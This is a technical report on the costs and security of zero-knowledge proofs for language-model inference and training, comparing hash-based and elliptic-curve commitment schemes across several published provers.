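Suppose a cheating prover commits to a list of symbols that differs from every codeword in at least a fraction δ of its positions. One query misses all the differences with probability at most 1 − δ, and q independent queries miss them with probability at most (1 − δ)^q. A larger δ therefore means fewer queries at the same security level. The verifier tests only the random combination of the columns, so if one column is far from the code, the combination must almost always be far from it too. How large δ can be depends on the distances for which mathematicians can prove this.

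Three values of δ matter in practice:

- (1 − ρ)/2, the unique-decoding radius. Within this distance, at most one codeword is close to any list of symbols.
- 1 − √ρ, the Johnson bound. This is the largest distance for which the proof systems in use have a general proof.
- 1 − ρ, called capacity. Many deployed systems chose their parameters on the assumption that the property holds up to this distance.

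The table shows the number of queries needed for an error of 2⁻⁷³·⁴, along with the prover's work for 2²⁴ values in 16 columns. The Johnson figures include the safety margin of 0.01 that Solberg uses.

| Rate | Multiplications for encoding | BLAKE3 calls | Queries, unique decoding | Queries, Johnson bound | Queries, capacity (unproved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.5 × 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁶ | 177 | 153 | 74 |
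| 1/4 | 7.4 × 10⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁶ | 109 | 76 | 37 |
| 1/8 | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 89 | 51 | 25 |
| 1/16 | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁷ | 81 | 38 | 19 |

Halving the rate doubles the prover's encoding and hashing work. It also reduces the number of queries, but each successive halving removes fewer. A rate of 1/2 therefore suits a prover with a large witness, and a low rate suits a final proof that many people will download.

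### A published security budget

Solberg's system uses a rate of 1/2, the Johnson bound and 153 queries. Each query contributes 0.48 bits of security, for a total of 73.4 bits. Proof of work adds another 30 bits, which brings the error to 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴. Before the prover can compute the query positions, it must solve a harder version of the hashing puzzle that protects the lookups. Solving the puzzle takes about 0.06 seconds at the hashing speed of Solberg's GPU.

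Without the proof of work, the same security would require 216 queries. Each query adds about 0.5 MiB of table data to a 4,096-token proof, so spending 0.06 seconds on the proof of work makes the proof more than 30 MiB smaller.

The queries provide the least security, but the lookups provide only slightly more, at about 104 bits. To reach 128 bits, a designer would need 205 queries and a larger extension field for the lookups. The extra queries would add about 26 MiB of table data.

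The budget relies on proven theorems, applied round by round. However, Solberg's opening mixes columns of different lengths and commits only after every second fold, and Solberg knows of no published theorem for exactly this combination under the Johnson bound. The bound on combining columns has about 60 bits to spare, so small losses in the round-by-round argument would not change the total.

### The proximity-gap conjectures since 2025

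The verifier relies on a property called a proximity gap. For any two lists of symbols a and b, either all the lists a + r·b, where r runs through the field, are within distance δ of the code, or almost none are. Goyal and Guruswami (2025) note in *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* that the known proofs for Reed–Solomon codes establish this property for δ up to the Johnson bound. The researchers who proved this conjectured that it holds up to capacity.

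In November 2025 a series of papers showed that this conjecture is false. According to *When Lists Go Super Saiyan*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, a prize offered by the Ethereum community motivated much of the work. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved the original conjecture and two related ones, on which the most efficient parameters of DEEP-FRI and WHIR depend. They proposed weaker versions that avoid their counterexamples. They also proved that a strong enough version would imply new results on list decoding, the old coding-theory problem of bounding how many codewords can lie near a given list of symbols. Proving such a version is therefore at least as hard as proving those results.

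These results left open whether the codes used in practice might be an exception, since provers evaluate their polynomials on groups of 2ᵏ points, which have much more structure than arbitrary sets. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) constructs a counterexample for such groups in prime fields. It applies at a distance from capacity proportional to 1/log n, where n is the codeword length. At that distance, some families a + r·b are not entirely close to the code but still contain a number of close lists that grows as a power of n.

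A cheating prover benefits only if the random r is in one of those lists, which is unlikely in a large extension field. The counterexample therefore removes the justification for parameters at capacity but does not by itself give a practical way to forge proofs. Fenzi and Sanso's attacks on codes that start in a small field are a more direct reason to avoid such parameters.

The range between the Johnson bound and the neighborhood of capacity was still an open problem in June 2026, according to a project led by Shaw (2026) to check these results by computer. Changing the code might avoid the problem. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves that proximity gaps hold up to capacity for folded Reed–Solomon codes, which group several neighboring symbols into one larger symbol. A prover using these codes would reveal more data with each query, offsetting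 part of the benefit.

### What proven bounds cost

At a rate of 1/2, moving from the capacity conjecture to the Johnson bound raises the number of queries from 74 to 153. In Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens, the 153 queries reveal 76 MiB of table data, and 74 queries would reveal 37 MiB. The proving time would be almost the same, because the prover encodes and hashes the whole table in either case.

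A designer could instead keep the number of queries near 74 by lowering the rate to 1/4, which would double the work of encoding and hashing. This work takes about 0.37 seconds per layer in the final passes of Solberg's 16,384-token proof, and the same again in the earlier commitment pass. The total is about 11 percent of the 6.5 seconds per layer, so doubling it would make proving about 11 percent slower. However, a KoalaBear codeword can have at most 2²⁴ symbols, so the longest columns, with 2²³ values, would have to be split in two at this rate. Each query would then reveal twice as many columns, which would cancel the benefit of using fewer queries. BabyBear would avoid this because its codewords can have up to 2²⁷ symbols.

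Proven bounds also require a larger extension field, which affects the combining and folding of columns but not the encoding. A designer can avoid most of this increase by using the unique-decoding radius, where the error from combining columns is about the codeword length divided by the field size. For 2²⁴ symbols in a degree-4 extension of KoalaBear, this error is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Using this radius takes 177 queries instead of 153.

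A future theorem could reduce the number of queries only to a limited extent. If someone proved a proximity gap up to 0.05 below capacity, a rate of 1/2 would still need 86 queries, a little over half the present number.

### Quantum attackers and the choice of hash function

Solberg's security figure means that an attacker with an ordinary computer would need about 2¹⁰³ hash computations. A quantum attacker could use Grover's search to find challenges that let a false proof pass in about the square root of that number, or 2⁵² steps. These steps would have to run one after another, each computing BLAKE3 on an error-corrected quantum computer, so the attack would be far harder than 2⁵² ordinary operations. Cancelling the speedup completely would require doubling the number of bits of security. With the same proof of work, that would take 369 queries and larger extension fields for the lookups.

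The Merkle trees need hashes long enough that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. With BLAKE3's 32-byte hashes, finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ ordinary operations. Longer hashes would mainly enlarge the proof, since each query adds a path of hashes for every tree it reads from.

BLAKE3 works on bits, which processors handle quickly but proof systems do not. Poseidon2 is built from field arithmetic, so its hashes are easier to prove. This matters in recursion, where a second proof shows that the verifier would accept the first. Xia and colleagues found that instruction throughput, not memory bandwidth, limited both functions on the A100.

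Solberg uses BLAKE3 throughout to avoid relying on a second hash function. Proving one call takes 5,344 committed values and about 1.3 microseconds in large batches. The verifier of a 4,096-token proof makes 4.2 million calls, so proving them would take 5.5 seconds, or 6 percent of the time for the original proof. This does not include the verifier's field arithmetic, for which Solberg has not yet built a circuit. On these figures, BLAKE3 is not a serious obstacle to recursion.

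### Why proofs reach megabytes

Even a single table needs a large proof. With Solberg's layout, each query into the 16-column example reveals 256 bytes of table data and about 2.2 kB of folded symbols and hashes, so the 153 queries add up to about 0.4 MB. A multilinear KZG opening of the same table takes 1,184 bytes.

A whole model has far more columns, and every query reveals four symbols from each. Solberg's 4,096-token proof has 32,600 columns, so the table data alone takes 76 MiB. Merkle paths, sumcheck messages and opening messages bring the total to 134.8 MiB. A 16,384-token proof of the same model takes 345.7 MiB.

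Proof size depends more on the number of columns than on the number of committed values. An earlier version of Solberg's prover used 84,800 columns and produced a 360 MiB proof. Packing small tables into shared columns removed more than half of the columns and increased the number of committed values by only 2.5 percent. Other changes, such as shared Merkle trees, reduced the proof size further.

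If each gradient step in training needed a 134.8 MiB proof, 10,000 steps would produce 1.4 TB of proofs. Recursion can compress them, and a low code rate in the final recursion layer keeps the result small. A developer can also wrap the result in an elliptic-curve proof of a few hundred bytes, but this gives up post-quantum security.

### The cost of zero knowledge

Hashing hides the symbols that the prover does not reveal, but each symbol that the queries reveal is a known linear combination of the secret values. Solberg's proof does not protect against this leak. Each proof reveals up to 612 symbols from every weight column. A column of 2²³ values has 2²⁴ symbols, and any half of them is enough to recover the column. Since every proof reveals a new random selection, about 19,000 proofs would disclose the entire model.

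In low-rank fine-tuning, the frozen base model is used in every step's proof, so a run of that length would leak the model. In full training, each version of the weights appears in only two proofs, for the step that produces it and the step that starts from it. Those proofs would still reveal combinations of weights, activations and training data.

To hide the symbols, the prover can add random values to each column before encoding it, at least one for each symbol it will reveal. For one proof this is 612 per column, which lengthens a column of 2²⁰ values by 0.06 percent but would outnumber the data values in a very short one. The prover must also add random polynomials to its sumcheck messages, since these depend on the secret values too.

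Reusing a hash-based commitment increases the number of random values needed to hide its contents. Over 10,000 steps, a frozen column would reveal up to 6.1 million symbols and need as many random values, several times the length of a 2²⁰-value column. The developer could instead periodically recommit to the frozen weights with new random values and prove that the weights have not changed. According to Solberg, the hiding commitment to the weights in Anthropic's FlashProve can be used for at most 688,127 batches. A blinded elliptic-curve commitment needs only one extra random number, although its openings also need masking.

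Comparing two hash-based neural-network provers suggests that zero knowledge need not multiply the proving time. FlashProve, which hides the weights, takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token on an H100. Solberg's prover, which hides nothing, takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds for a dense model on an RTX PRO 6000. The models, input lengths and GPUs differ, so the comparison can't isolate how much time hiding the weights adds, and no published experiment measures the same prover with and without zero knowledge. FlashProve's proofs are smaller, at 18.8 MB per request, but they cover at most 1,024 tokens and by default check only one output token, whereas Solberg's cover the whole reply.

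## Comparing both designs on the same neural network

Xia and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, proving the same transformer block with two elliptic-curve commitments and a hash-based one. The hash-based prover was about 1.5 times faster. The gap looks much larger on whole language models, where zkLLM, an elliptic-curve prover from 2024, takes 40 to 60 times as long per parameter and token as hash-based provers from 2026. Newer GPUs and better software account for much of that difference.

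### One transformer block, three commitments

All three runs used Expander on the CPUs of a 192-core server, without a GPU. Expander follows GKR, the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Each time is the median of three runs.

| Commitment | Field | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyrax | BN254 (254 bits) | 13.5 s | 5.8 s | 0.96 MB |
| KZG | BN254 (254 bits) | 14.2 s | 6.1 s | 0.90 MB |
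| Orion (hash-based) | Mersenne31 (31 bits) | 9.3 s | 2.4 s | 6.56 MB |

The hash-based proof is about seven times larger, but the verifier checks it in less than half the time.

The commitment explains little of the speedup. A GKR prover commits mainly to the circuit's inputs and uses sumchecks to connect the layers, so committing and opening took only 1.6 to 5.5 percent of the proving time in these runs. Eliminating the time spent on the commitment would have saved at most 0.8 seconds of the KZG run, whereas switching to Orion saved 4.9 seconds. The sumchecks took 80 to 85 percent of the proving time, or about 11 seconds with Hyrax and 7.5 seconds with Orion. They don't use the commitment until the end, so the smaller field is the most likely reason they became faster.

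Expander could in principle combine a hash-based commitment with the 254-bit field, which would isolate the effect of the commitment. This would not change the practical result much, because a developer who gives up elliptic curves can also use the small field.

Xia and colleagues give the field of the Orion run as "M31×16" without explaining the 16, and its meaning could change the result substantially. It probably refers to vector instructions that handle sixteen numbers at once, since a 512-bit processor register holds sixteen 31-bit numbers. These could be sixteen values from one block, or one value from each of sixteen copies of the block. If the proof covers sixteen copies, each copy would take only 0.58 seconds, 23 times less than with Hyrax and 25 times less than with KZG.

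Sixteen copies are plausible given how much faster small-field arithmetic is. A 254-bit multiplication takes 32 word multiplications on a processor, while one vector instruction can multiply sixteen small numbers. The sumchecks for a single block should therefore have become more than 1.5 times faster, even with random challenges from an extension field. But this evidence is indirect, and the measured speedup for the block remains about 1.5.

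The test also doesn't control for security level, and Xia and colleagues didn't time this block running without a proof, so the times can't be converted into a prover overhead.

### How much a cheaper commitment could save in other provers

Expander spends an unusually small share of its time on commitments. The table shows how much faster other elliptic-curve provers would be if the listed commitment work took no time. The shares come from measurements by Xia and colleagues.

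| Prover and workload | Commitment | Share of proving time | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, one block | Hyrax or KZG | up to 5.5% (committing and opening) | 1.06 |
| zkLLM, one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, 2,048 tokens | Hyrax-style | 25.5% (opening) | 1.3 |
| DeepProve, 270-million-parameter model on a GPU | HyperKZG | up to 34% (committing and opening) | 1.5 |
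| ZKTorch, small feed-forward network | KZG | 56.3% (committing) | 2.3 |

A hash-based commitment still takes time, so changing only the commitment would save less time in practice. Any larger gain has to come from the field, the protocol or the software.

DeepProve is a 2026 system that proves entire generated replies from small language models. Xia and colleagues ran it only with HyperKZG, so their results don't provide another comparison of commitments on the same network.

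### Whole forward passes per parameter and token

Three provers with a known type of commitment have published times for language models with more than 10 billion parameters. No two were timed on the same model, so Solberg divides each proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, which gives picoseconds (10⁻¹² seconds) per parameter per token.

zkLLM uses sumchecks for matrix operations, a lookup argument for non-linear functions and a separate protocol for attention. It works in the 255-bit field of BLS12-381. Its published time is 803 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model with 2,048 tokens, on one A100. The normalized time is

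803 s / (13.0 × 10⁹ × 2,048) = 30.2 picoseconds.

Sable, Solberg's prover, covers all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B. Each test sequence ends with 16 tokens that the model generated, and the proof also checks that the model chose them correctly. The remaining tokens are random, but this has little effect on the time. A prompt of ordinary text took 92.3 seconds, compared with 92.5 for random tokens.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it, so a customer can detect whether a routing service substituted a cheaper model. Anthropic also suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development.

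According to Solberg, FlashProve commits with Reed–Solomon codes and Merkle trees. Its developers proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but only tested the programs that implement it. Their benchmark uses Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that activates only 16.15 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token.

The table gives these results along with others that Xia and colleagues collected or measured. For mixture-of-experts models, it counts only the active parameters.

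| Prover | Commitment | Model | Tokens | GPU | Time | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, published | Elliptic-curve | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| zkLLM, rerun | Elliptic-curve | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 1,530 s (from one layer) | 107 |
| zkLLMPoT | Not given | 13 billion | 512 | A100 | 131 s | 20 |
| Sable | Hash-based | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
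| Sable | Hash-based | Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 253 s | 0.48 |
| Sable | Hash-based | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 0.75 |
| Sable | Hash-based | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3.3 billion active | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 6.3 |
| FlashProve | Hash-based | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion active | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Attestable | Not given | Gemma 4 31B | Not given | H100 | 53 tokens/s | 0.61 |

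Attestable, a company that sells proofs of inference, reported its figure on its own blog. Xia and colleagues reran zkLLM using a newer, reorganized version of the code on a slower type of A100. They timed one layer at 47.8 seconds and multiplied by 32, and they caution that this does not replicate the published result. Still, the rerun suggests that zkLLM's published figure of 30.2 picoseconds is not too high.

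FlashProve's 223 seconds are for a batch of 24 prompts, or 9.3 seconds per prompt. Batching can lower the time per prompt because the prover shares some work across the batch. With Sable, proving four sequences together takes 2.7 times as long as proving one, partly because the prover shares the work on the weights among them.

### When the normalization fails

Dividing proving time by parameter count works best for models of similar width and structure. A layer's parameters grow with the square of its width, while its activations grow in proportion to its width. The prover's work depends mostly on activations, so a narrow model takes more time per parameter. LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen2.5-32B are both 5,120 wide, so the comparison between zkLLM and Sable is reasonable with respect to width.

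The number of attention heads also affects how long Sable takes. Qwen3-32B has nearly as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B but 64 query heads instead of 40. For 4,096 tokens, Sable takes 122 seconds on Qwen3-32B and 92.5 seconds on Qwen2.5-32B.

Mixture-of-experts models distort the comparison more. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable takes up to 6.3 picoseconds per active parameter, partly because the work for attention and for committing to all 30.5 billion weights does not shrink when each token uses fewer experts. Dividing by all parameters instead gives 0.68 picoseconds, almost the same as for Qwen2.5-32B. For FlashProve's model, the same change lowers the result from 0.56 to 0.02 picoseconds. The close agreement between FlashProve and Sable on dense models is therefore partly a coincidence of the chosen unit.

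### Elliptic-curve provers since zkLLM

zkLLM is two years older than the hash-based systems, so a fair comparison should include a newer elliptic-curve prover. The candidates have mostly run much smaller models, for which time per token on the same network is more informative than time per parameter.

GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and a width of 768, has been a common test. zkGPT, a 2025 system, takes 21.8 seconds to produce a proof on a server processor. Xia and colleagues infer from the matrix sizes that the input had 32 tokens, which gives 0.68 seconds per token. In the zkGPT paper's tests, zkLLM took 15.8 seconds for the same model, or 0.49 seconds per token if the input was the same. DeepProve's published peak rates equal 0.34 to 0.47 seconds per token on server processors.

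On this small model, DeepProve without a GPU is thus at least as fast as zkLLM with one. The normalized unit would be misleading here, because zkLLM's 15.8 seconds would come to about 4,000 picoseconds per parameter and token, more than 130 times its result for LLaMA-2-13B.

DeepProve's rates probably exclude the time spent building the witness. Xia and colleagues repeated one of its tests, on a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model with 512 tokens, and measured 57 tokens per minute, close to the published 64. At that rate the proof would take about 540 seconds, but the complete run took 1,615. DeepProve spent the first two-thirds of the run executing the quantized model to build the witness, before its proving timer started. The rate is 19 tokens per minute when that stage is included.

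On an A100, the same model with 1,024 tokens took 1,278 seconds including the witness, or 48 tokens per minute. Xia and colleagues could not get DeepProve to prove a 7-billion-parameter model in any configuration, so its performance at that scale is unknown.

At 13 billion parameters, *zkLLMPoT* has the fastest 2026 result that might use elliptic curves. It takes 131 seconds for 512 tokens, or about 20 picoseconds per parameter and token, a third less than zkLLM. But *zkLLMPoT* covers only some of the model's operations, and its shorter input reduces the attention work. So neither DeepProve nor *zkLLMPoT* shows that elliptic-curve provers have caught up with Sable and FlashProve on large models.

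### Overheads and their reference runs

The published overheads of the hash-based provers range from 17 to 93, but they are relative to different reference runs. Solberg divides by the time a purpose-built engine takes to run the same integer model, which gives an overhead of 50 for one 4,096-token sequence, 45 for four such sequences and 41 for 16,384 tokens. A developer would normally use faster software. SGLang, a common serving program, does the work of the 4,096-token run in about 1.06 seconds with 8-bit floating point (FP8). Relative to that time, the overhead is about 90.

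The split between prompt tokens and generated tokens matters even more. A language model processes its prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill, and then generates its reply one token at a time. Generation is slow because the GPU has to read all the weights again for each token. A prover handles all the tokens together, so a generated token takes about as much proving time as a prompt token. In Solberg's test, SGLang spends more than half its time generating the last few tokens, but they add almost nothing to the proving time.

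Solberg's measurements allow the same 92.5-second proof to be compared with several reference runs:

| Reference run for 4,096 tokens | Time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Integer engine, prompt and 16 new tokens | 1.86 s | 50 |
| SGLang with FP8, prompt and 16 new tokens | 1.06 s | 87 |
| SGLang with 16-bit floating point, prefill only | 0.72 s | 128 |
| SGLang with FP8, prefill only | 0.46 s | 201 |

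The overhead can be far lower for a long reply. SGLang takes 20.7 seconds to process a 4,096-token prompt and generate 512 tokens when it serves a single user. Proving the whole exchange at Sable's usual rate per token would take about 104 seconds, an overhead of 5x. When SGLang serves 32 users at once, it needs 1.4 seconds of GPU time per reply, so the overhead rises to about 74x.

Training processes every token of a batch in parallel, as prefill does, so the prefill ratios are the relevant ones for estimating the overhead of proving training. The arithmetic that developers use for training is also closer to 16-bit floating point. Sable's prover overhead, as defined here, is about 130.

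FlashProve's published overhead is already measured relative to prefill time. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives it as 71 to 93 times the prefill time on eight H100s using FP8 and the serving program vLLM. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives 70 to 95 times. FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100, so the ratio corresponds to a prefill rate of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. The comparable figure for Sable, also relative to FP8 prefill, is 201 times. However, FlashProve's proving rate is for batches of 24 prompts, whereas this Sable figure is for a single sequence.

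A slow reference run can make a prover look better than it is. Sable's overhead for Qwen3-30B-A3B is 17, the lowest figure in Solberg's tests, because Solberg's engine takes 201 milliseconds to generate each token with this model, five times as long as with the larger Qwen3-32B. The overhead is 41 when measured against the engine's prefill alone.

zkLLM's overhead needs the largest correction. Xia and colleagues list a ratio of 249 for the 2,048-token run, in which zkLLM proved one layer in 47.8 seconds. The reference time must then be 0.19 seconds. But one layer of this model takes about 0.9 trillion floating-point operations, which an A100 can finish in 6 milliseconds at half its peak speed. All 32 layers would take 0.18 seconds. The ratio therefore seems to divide the proof of one layer by an ordinary run of the entire model. If so, the overhead for the whole model is about 8,000.

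The published time of 803 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter model gives a lower estimate of the overhead. Scaling the reference time by the number of parameters gives 0.36 seconds for this model, so the estimated overhead is about 2,200 times. The published slowdowns for DeepProve range from 24 to about 1,000 times.

### Correcting for the GPU

Sable is 40 to 63 times faster per parameter and token than the published zkLLM run, but it ran on an RTX PRO 6000, which is several years newer than zkLLM's A100. The newer GPU has 3.5 times as many cores and a clock nearly twice as fast. If proving speed grew in proportion to both, the GPU would account for a factor of about 6, leaving a factor of 7 to 10 from other differences.

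Proving speed probably grows less than that, because many steps depend on memory bandwidth. In Solberg's cost model, which accounts for arithmetic and memory traffic separately, the RTX PRO 6000 performs about as well as an H100 for this work. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the fastest H100 has about 1.7 times the integer throughput of an A100 and 2.2 times the memory bandwidth. Dividing by 2 to adjust for the hardware leaves a factor of 20 to 30.

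Comparing overheads also corrects for the GPU, because each overhead is relative to an ordinary run on similar hardware. zkLLM's estimated overhead of 2,200 is about 17 times Sable's 128. A factor of roughly 20 therefore seems most likely after this correction.

### Correcting for zero knowledge and exactness

zkLLM hides the model's weights, while Sable's proof reveals some information about them. Comparing zkLLM with FlashProve avoids this problem because both are zero-knowledge. The unadjusted difference is a factor of 54, or about 27 after halving it for the H100. FlashProve's time is for a batch of 24 prompts and zkLLM's is for a single sequence, so part of this difference may come from sharing work across the batch. Large training batches could offer a similar saving.

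Sable's proof gives a stronger guarantee than zkLLM's. It fixes every rounding in the integer model, whereas zkLLM approximates the non-linear functions and does not define one exact integer result. zkLLM would need additional checks to give the same guarantee. However, Sable also has less work to do because it uses an 8-bit format. Solberg estimates that using wider numbers for attention's queries, keys and probabilities would multiply Sable's proving time by 1.45 for 4,096 tokens and by 2.02 for 16,384, but Sable would still be much faster than zkLLM even with the larger factor.

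Song objects that all of these systems prove an integer or fixed-point model while providers serve a floating-point one. When the two models produce different tokens, an honest provider can't prove the response it gave. Song's *FlashProve-Next* instead checks randomly chosen parts of the floating-point computation, allowing for rounding errors. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. One proof for the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time, so this approach has not yet reduced proving time for small models.

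### Correcting for the age of the software

Solberg's records show that engineering can make a prover substantially faster without changing the field or commitment. Late in development, a 4,096-token proof took 133 seconds. Replaying recorded sequences of GPU operations, instead of launching each one separately, reduced this to 106 seconds. Further changes reduced it to 92.5 seconds, making the prover 1.4 times faster than before these two steps. Earlier changes had already removed many delays in which the GPU waited for the main processor.

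Similar work on zkLLM had mixed results. Xia and colleagues made four changes to its code and timed one layer with 1,024 tokens after each. Keeping the prover running between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and avoiding transfers to disk saved 1.3. The bucket method for elliptic-curve sums added 1.3 seconds, and a new way of generating the witness added 2.2. Together, the changes reduced the total from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They stress that these results do not establish a limit on what better software could achieve.

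The breakdown of zkLLM's time suggests room for improvement. With 2,048 tokens, it spends 44 percent of its time generating the witness, before any cryptography, and another 25.5 percent opening the commitments. If both took no time, zkLLM would be 3.3 times faster, still far from the factor of roughly 20 that remains after the hardware correction. The other 30 percent includes the sumchecks and lookups, where a 31-bit or 64-bit field directly reduces the arithmetic. In Sable's profile for 4,096 tokens, the passes that commit to the data and open it take 36 percent of the time per layer, including the time to recompute the witness, and the sumchecks and lookups take most of the rest.

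## Measured costs of proving training steps

A proof of training covers the backward pass and the update as well as the forward pass. Published proving times for neural-network training steps exist for five systems, but none allows the kind of comparison between commitments that Expander provides for a forward pass. The two systems with a known commitment, zkDL and VeriLoRA, both use elliptic curves.

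zkDL and Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, prove full training of image classifiers. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoRA*, and Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (VFT), prove low-rank fine-tuning of language models. VeriDP, which Xia and colleagues describe and re-ran, proves differentially private training, a method that limits how much any single example can affect the model.

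| System | What the proof covers | Commitment and field | Model and batch | Hardware | Time per step | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Gradient step | Hyrax, about 256 bits | 8 layers, 10 million parameters, 64 images | GPU | Under 1 s | – |
| Kaizen | Gradient step and all earlier steps | – | VGG-11, 10 million parameters, 16 images | – | 22 min | 1.36 MB |
| VeriLoRA | Low-rank fine-tuning step | Hyrax on BLS12-381, 255 bits | 3 to 13 billion parameters, 1 text | A100 | 122–249 s | 136–233 MB (commitments only) |
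| VFT | Low-rank fine-tuning step with AdamW | – | Model size not reported, 2,048 tokens | 2–4 GPUs with 80 GB | 16.8–31.2 s | 4–6 MB for the whole run |
| VeriDP | Clipping and noise in private training | GKR, commitment work near zero | Up to 11.2 million parameters | One CPU core | 0.34–8.5 s per example | 3.5–3.9 kB in small tests |

### How zkDL handles ReLU and stacks its steps

zkDL proves matrix products with the sumcheck described for the example layer, so most of its design concerns ReLU. For each ReLU input z, the prover commits to the absolute value m and to a bit s, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. If a is the ReLU output, and dz and da are the gradients for z and a, the proof must show three equations:

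z = m·(2s − 1)

a = m·s

dz = da·s

The verifier draws a random r, and the prover shows that

(z − m·(2s − 1)) + r·(a − m·s) + r²·(dz − da·s) = 0

If any of the three equations is false, this sum is zero for at most two values of r. The entry −11 in the modulo 97 example has m = 11 and s = 0, so a and dz must both be 0. If the prover claimed a = 11, the sum would be 11r, which is zero only when r is zero.

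These equations refer only to committed tables, so the prover doesn't have to go through the layers in order. Sun and colleagues stack tables of the same shape from different layers and training steps, then prove all their matrix products together. For N products, the first log₂ N rounds of the sumcheck combine them into one, and the remaining rounds are the same as for a single product. Eight layers over 16 steps give 128 products of each kind, so stacking them adds only seven rounds.

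Stacking also shortens the commitments. A Hyrax commitment grows with the square root of the table's size, so one commitment to 128 stacked tables is about 11 times smaller than 128 separate ones combined. The prover still processes every value, but long tables use a GPU more fully than short ones.

On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the prover takes less than a second per update with a batch size of 64. One pass over the 50,000 training images takes 782 updates, so proving the whole pass takes at most about 13 minutes.

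### Why Kaizen takes so much longer

Kaizen's preprint reports 22 minutes per step for a network with about as many parameters as zkDL's and a quarter of the batch size. *zkLLMPoT* cites about 15 minutes for Kaizen, probably from the later conference version. zkDL is therefore at least 900 times faster per step, or 1,300 times faster by the preprint's figure. At 22 minutes per step, proving one pass over 50,000 images in batches of 16 would take about 48 days.

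Part of the gap comes from the difference in networks. VGG-11 is convolutional, so it applies each small filter at every position in the image and produces many more activations per weight. The 10-million-parameter VGG-11 is the version for 32-by-32-pixel images and has about 150,000 activations per image, compared with about 7,000 for zkDL's network. Multiplying by the batch sizes gives 2.4 million activations per step for Kaizen and 0.46 million for zkDL, a factor of 5. If proving time grew in proportion to activations, a factor of 170 to 250 would remain.

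Hardware could account for most of the difference between zkDL's and Kaizen's proving times. zkDL runs on a GPU, while Kaizen's times probably come from a CPU, which can be hundreds of times slower at elliptic-curve sums.

Kaizen also does work that zkDL leaves out. After each step, its prover makes a new proof that covers the whole run so far, which includes proving that the previous proof was valid. The developer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance, and the verifier needs 103 milliseconds however long the run was. Kaizen is 43 times faster than a generic method for such recursive proofs, but the recursion still adds work to every step. Because of all these differences, the gap between the two systems can't be used to tell which type of commitment is faster.

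### What VeriLoRA proves

VeriLoRA's low-rank matrices, A and B, modify only the value projection in each attention block, one of seven large weight matrices in a LLaMA layer. The other weights stay frozen, but the proof still covers the full forward pass and the gradient's path back through the layers. The prover computes the full-size gradient for the value projection, then multiplies it by B to get the gradient for A and by A to get the gradient for B. The proof therefore contains one full weight gradient per layer, instead of the seven that ordinary training needs.

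Several of VeriLoRA's methods require more work than an elliptic-curve prover needs:

- To prove a transposition, the prover pairs each entry with its counterpart in the transposed matrix and looks up the pair in a table of equal pairs. A sumcheck prover doesn't need these lookups.
- To prove an element-by-element product, the prover looks up both factors and the result in a multiplication table. A sumcheck could prove these products directly. A table with 2¹⁶ rows, the size VeriLoRA uses, can hold all products of two 8-bit numbers but not of wider ones.
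- For softmax, the prover splits each input into five digits, looks up an exponential for each one and multiplies the five results. Solberg's prover needs one lookup per attention score.
- The lookup argument requires a commitment to one fraction per lookup, so the prover loses the discount for small values.

VeriLoRA's times are therefore a poor guide to the best an elliptic-curve prover could do on training.

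Liao and colleagues measured six models with one text per batch. Proving took from 122 seconds for LLaMA-3.2-3B to 249 seconds for OPT-13B. Commitment time, which they list separately, ranged from 156 to 554 seconds. Committing to OPT-13B took 1.8 times as long as committing to LLaMA-2-13B, although the models have about the same number of parameters and their commitments differ in size by only 4 percent.

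The proving time per step depends on whether the prover has to repeat this commitment work. Liao and colleagues say the commitments cover intermediate computations, which change at every step. If so, the total for OPT-13B would be 803 seconds per step. However, based on the cost shares that Xia and colleagues later measured, per-step commitments for a 7-billion-parameter model take at most about 78 seconds of the published commitment time of 232 seconds. The rest is probably for the frozen weights, which the prover commits to only once per run.

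### Checking VeriLoRA's overhead

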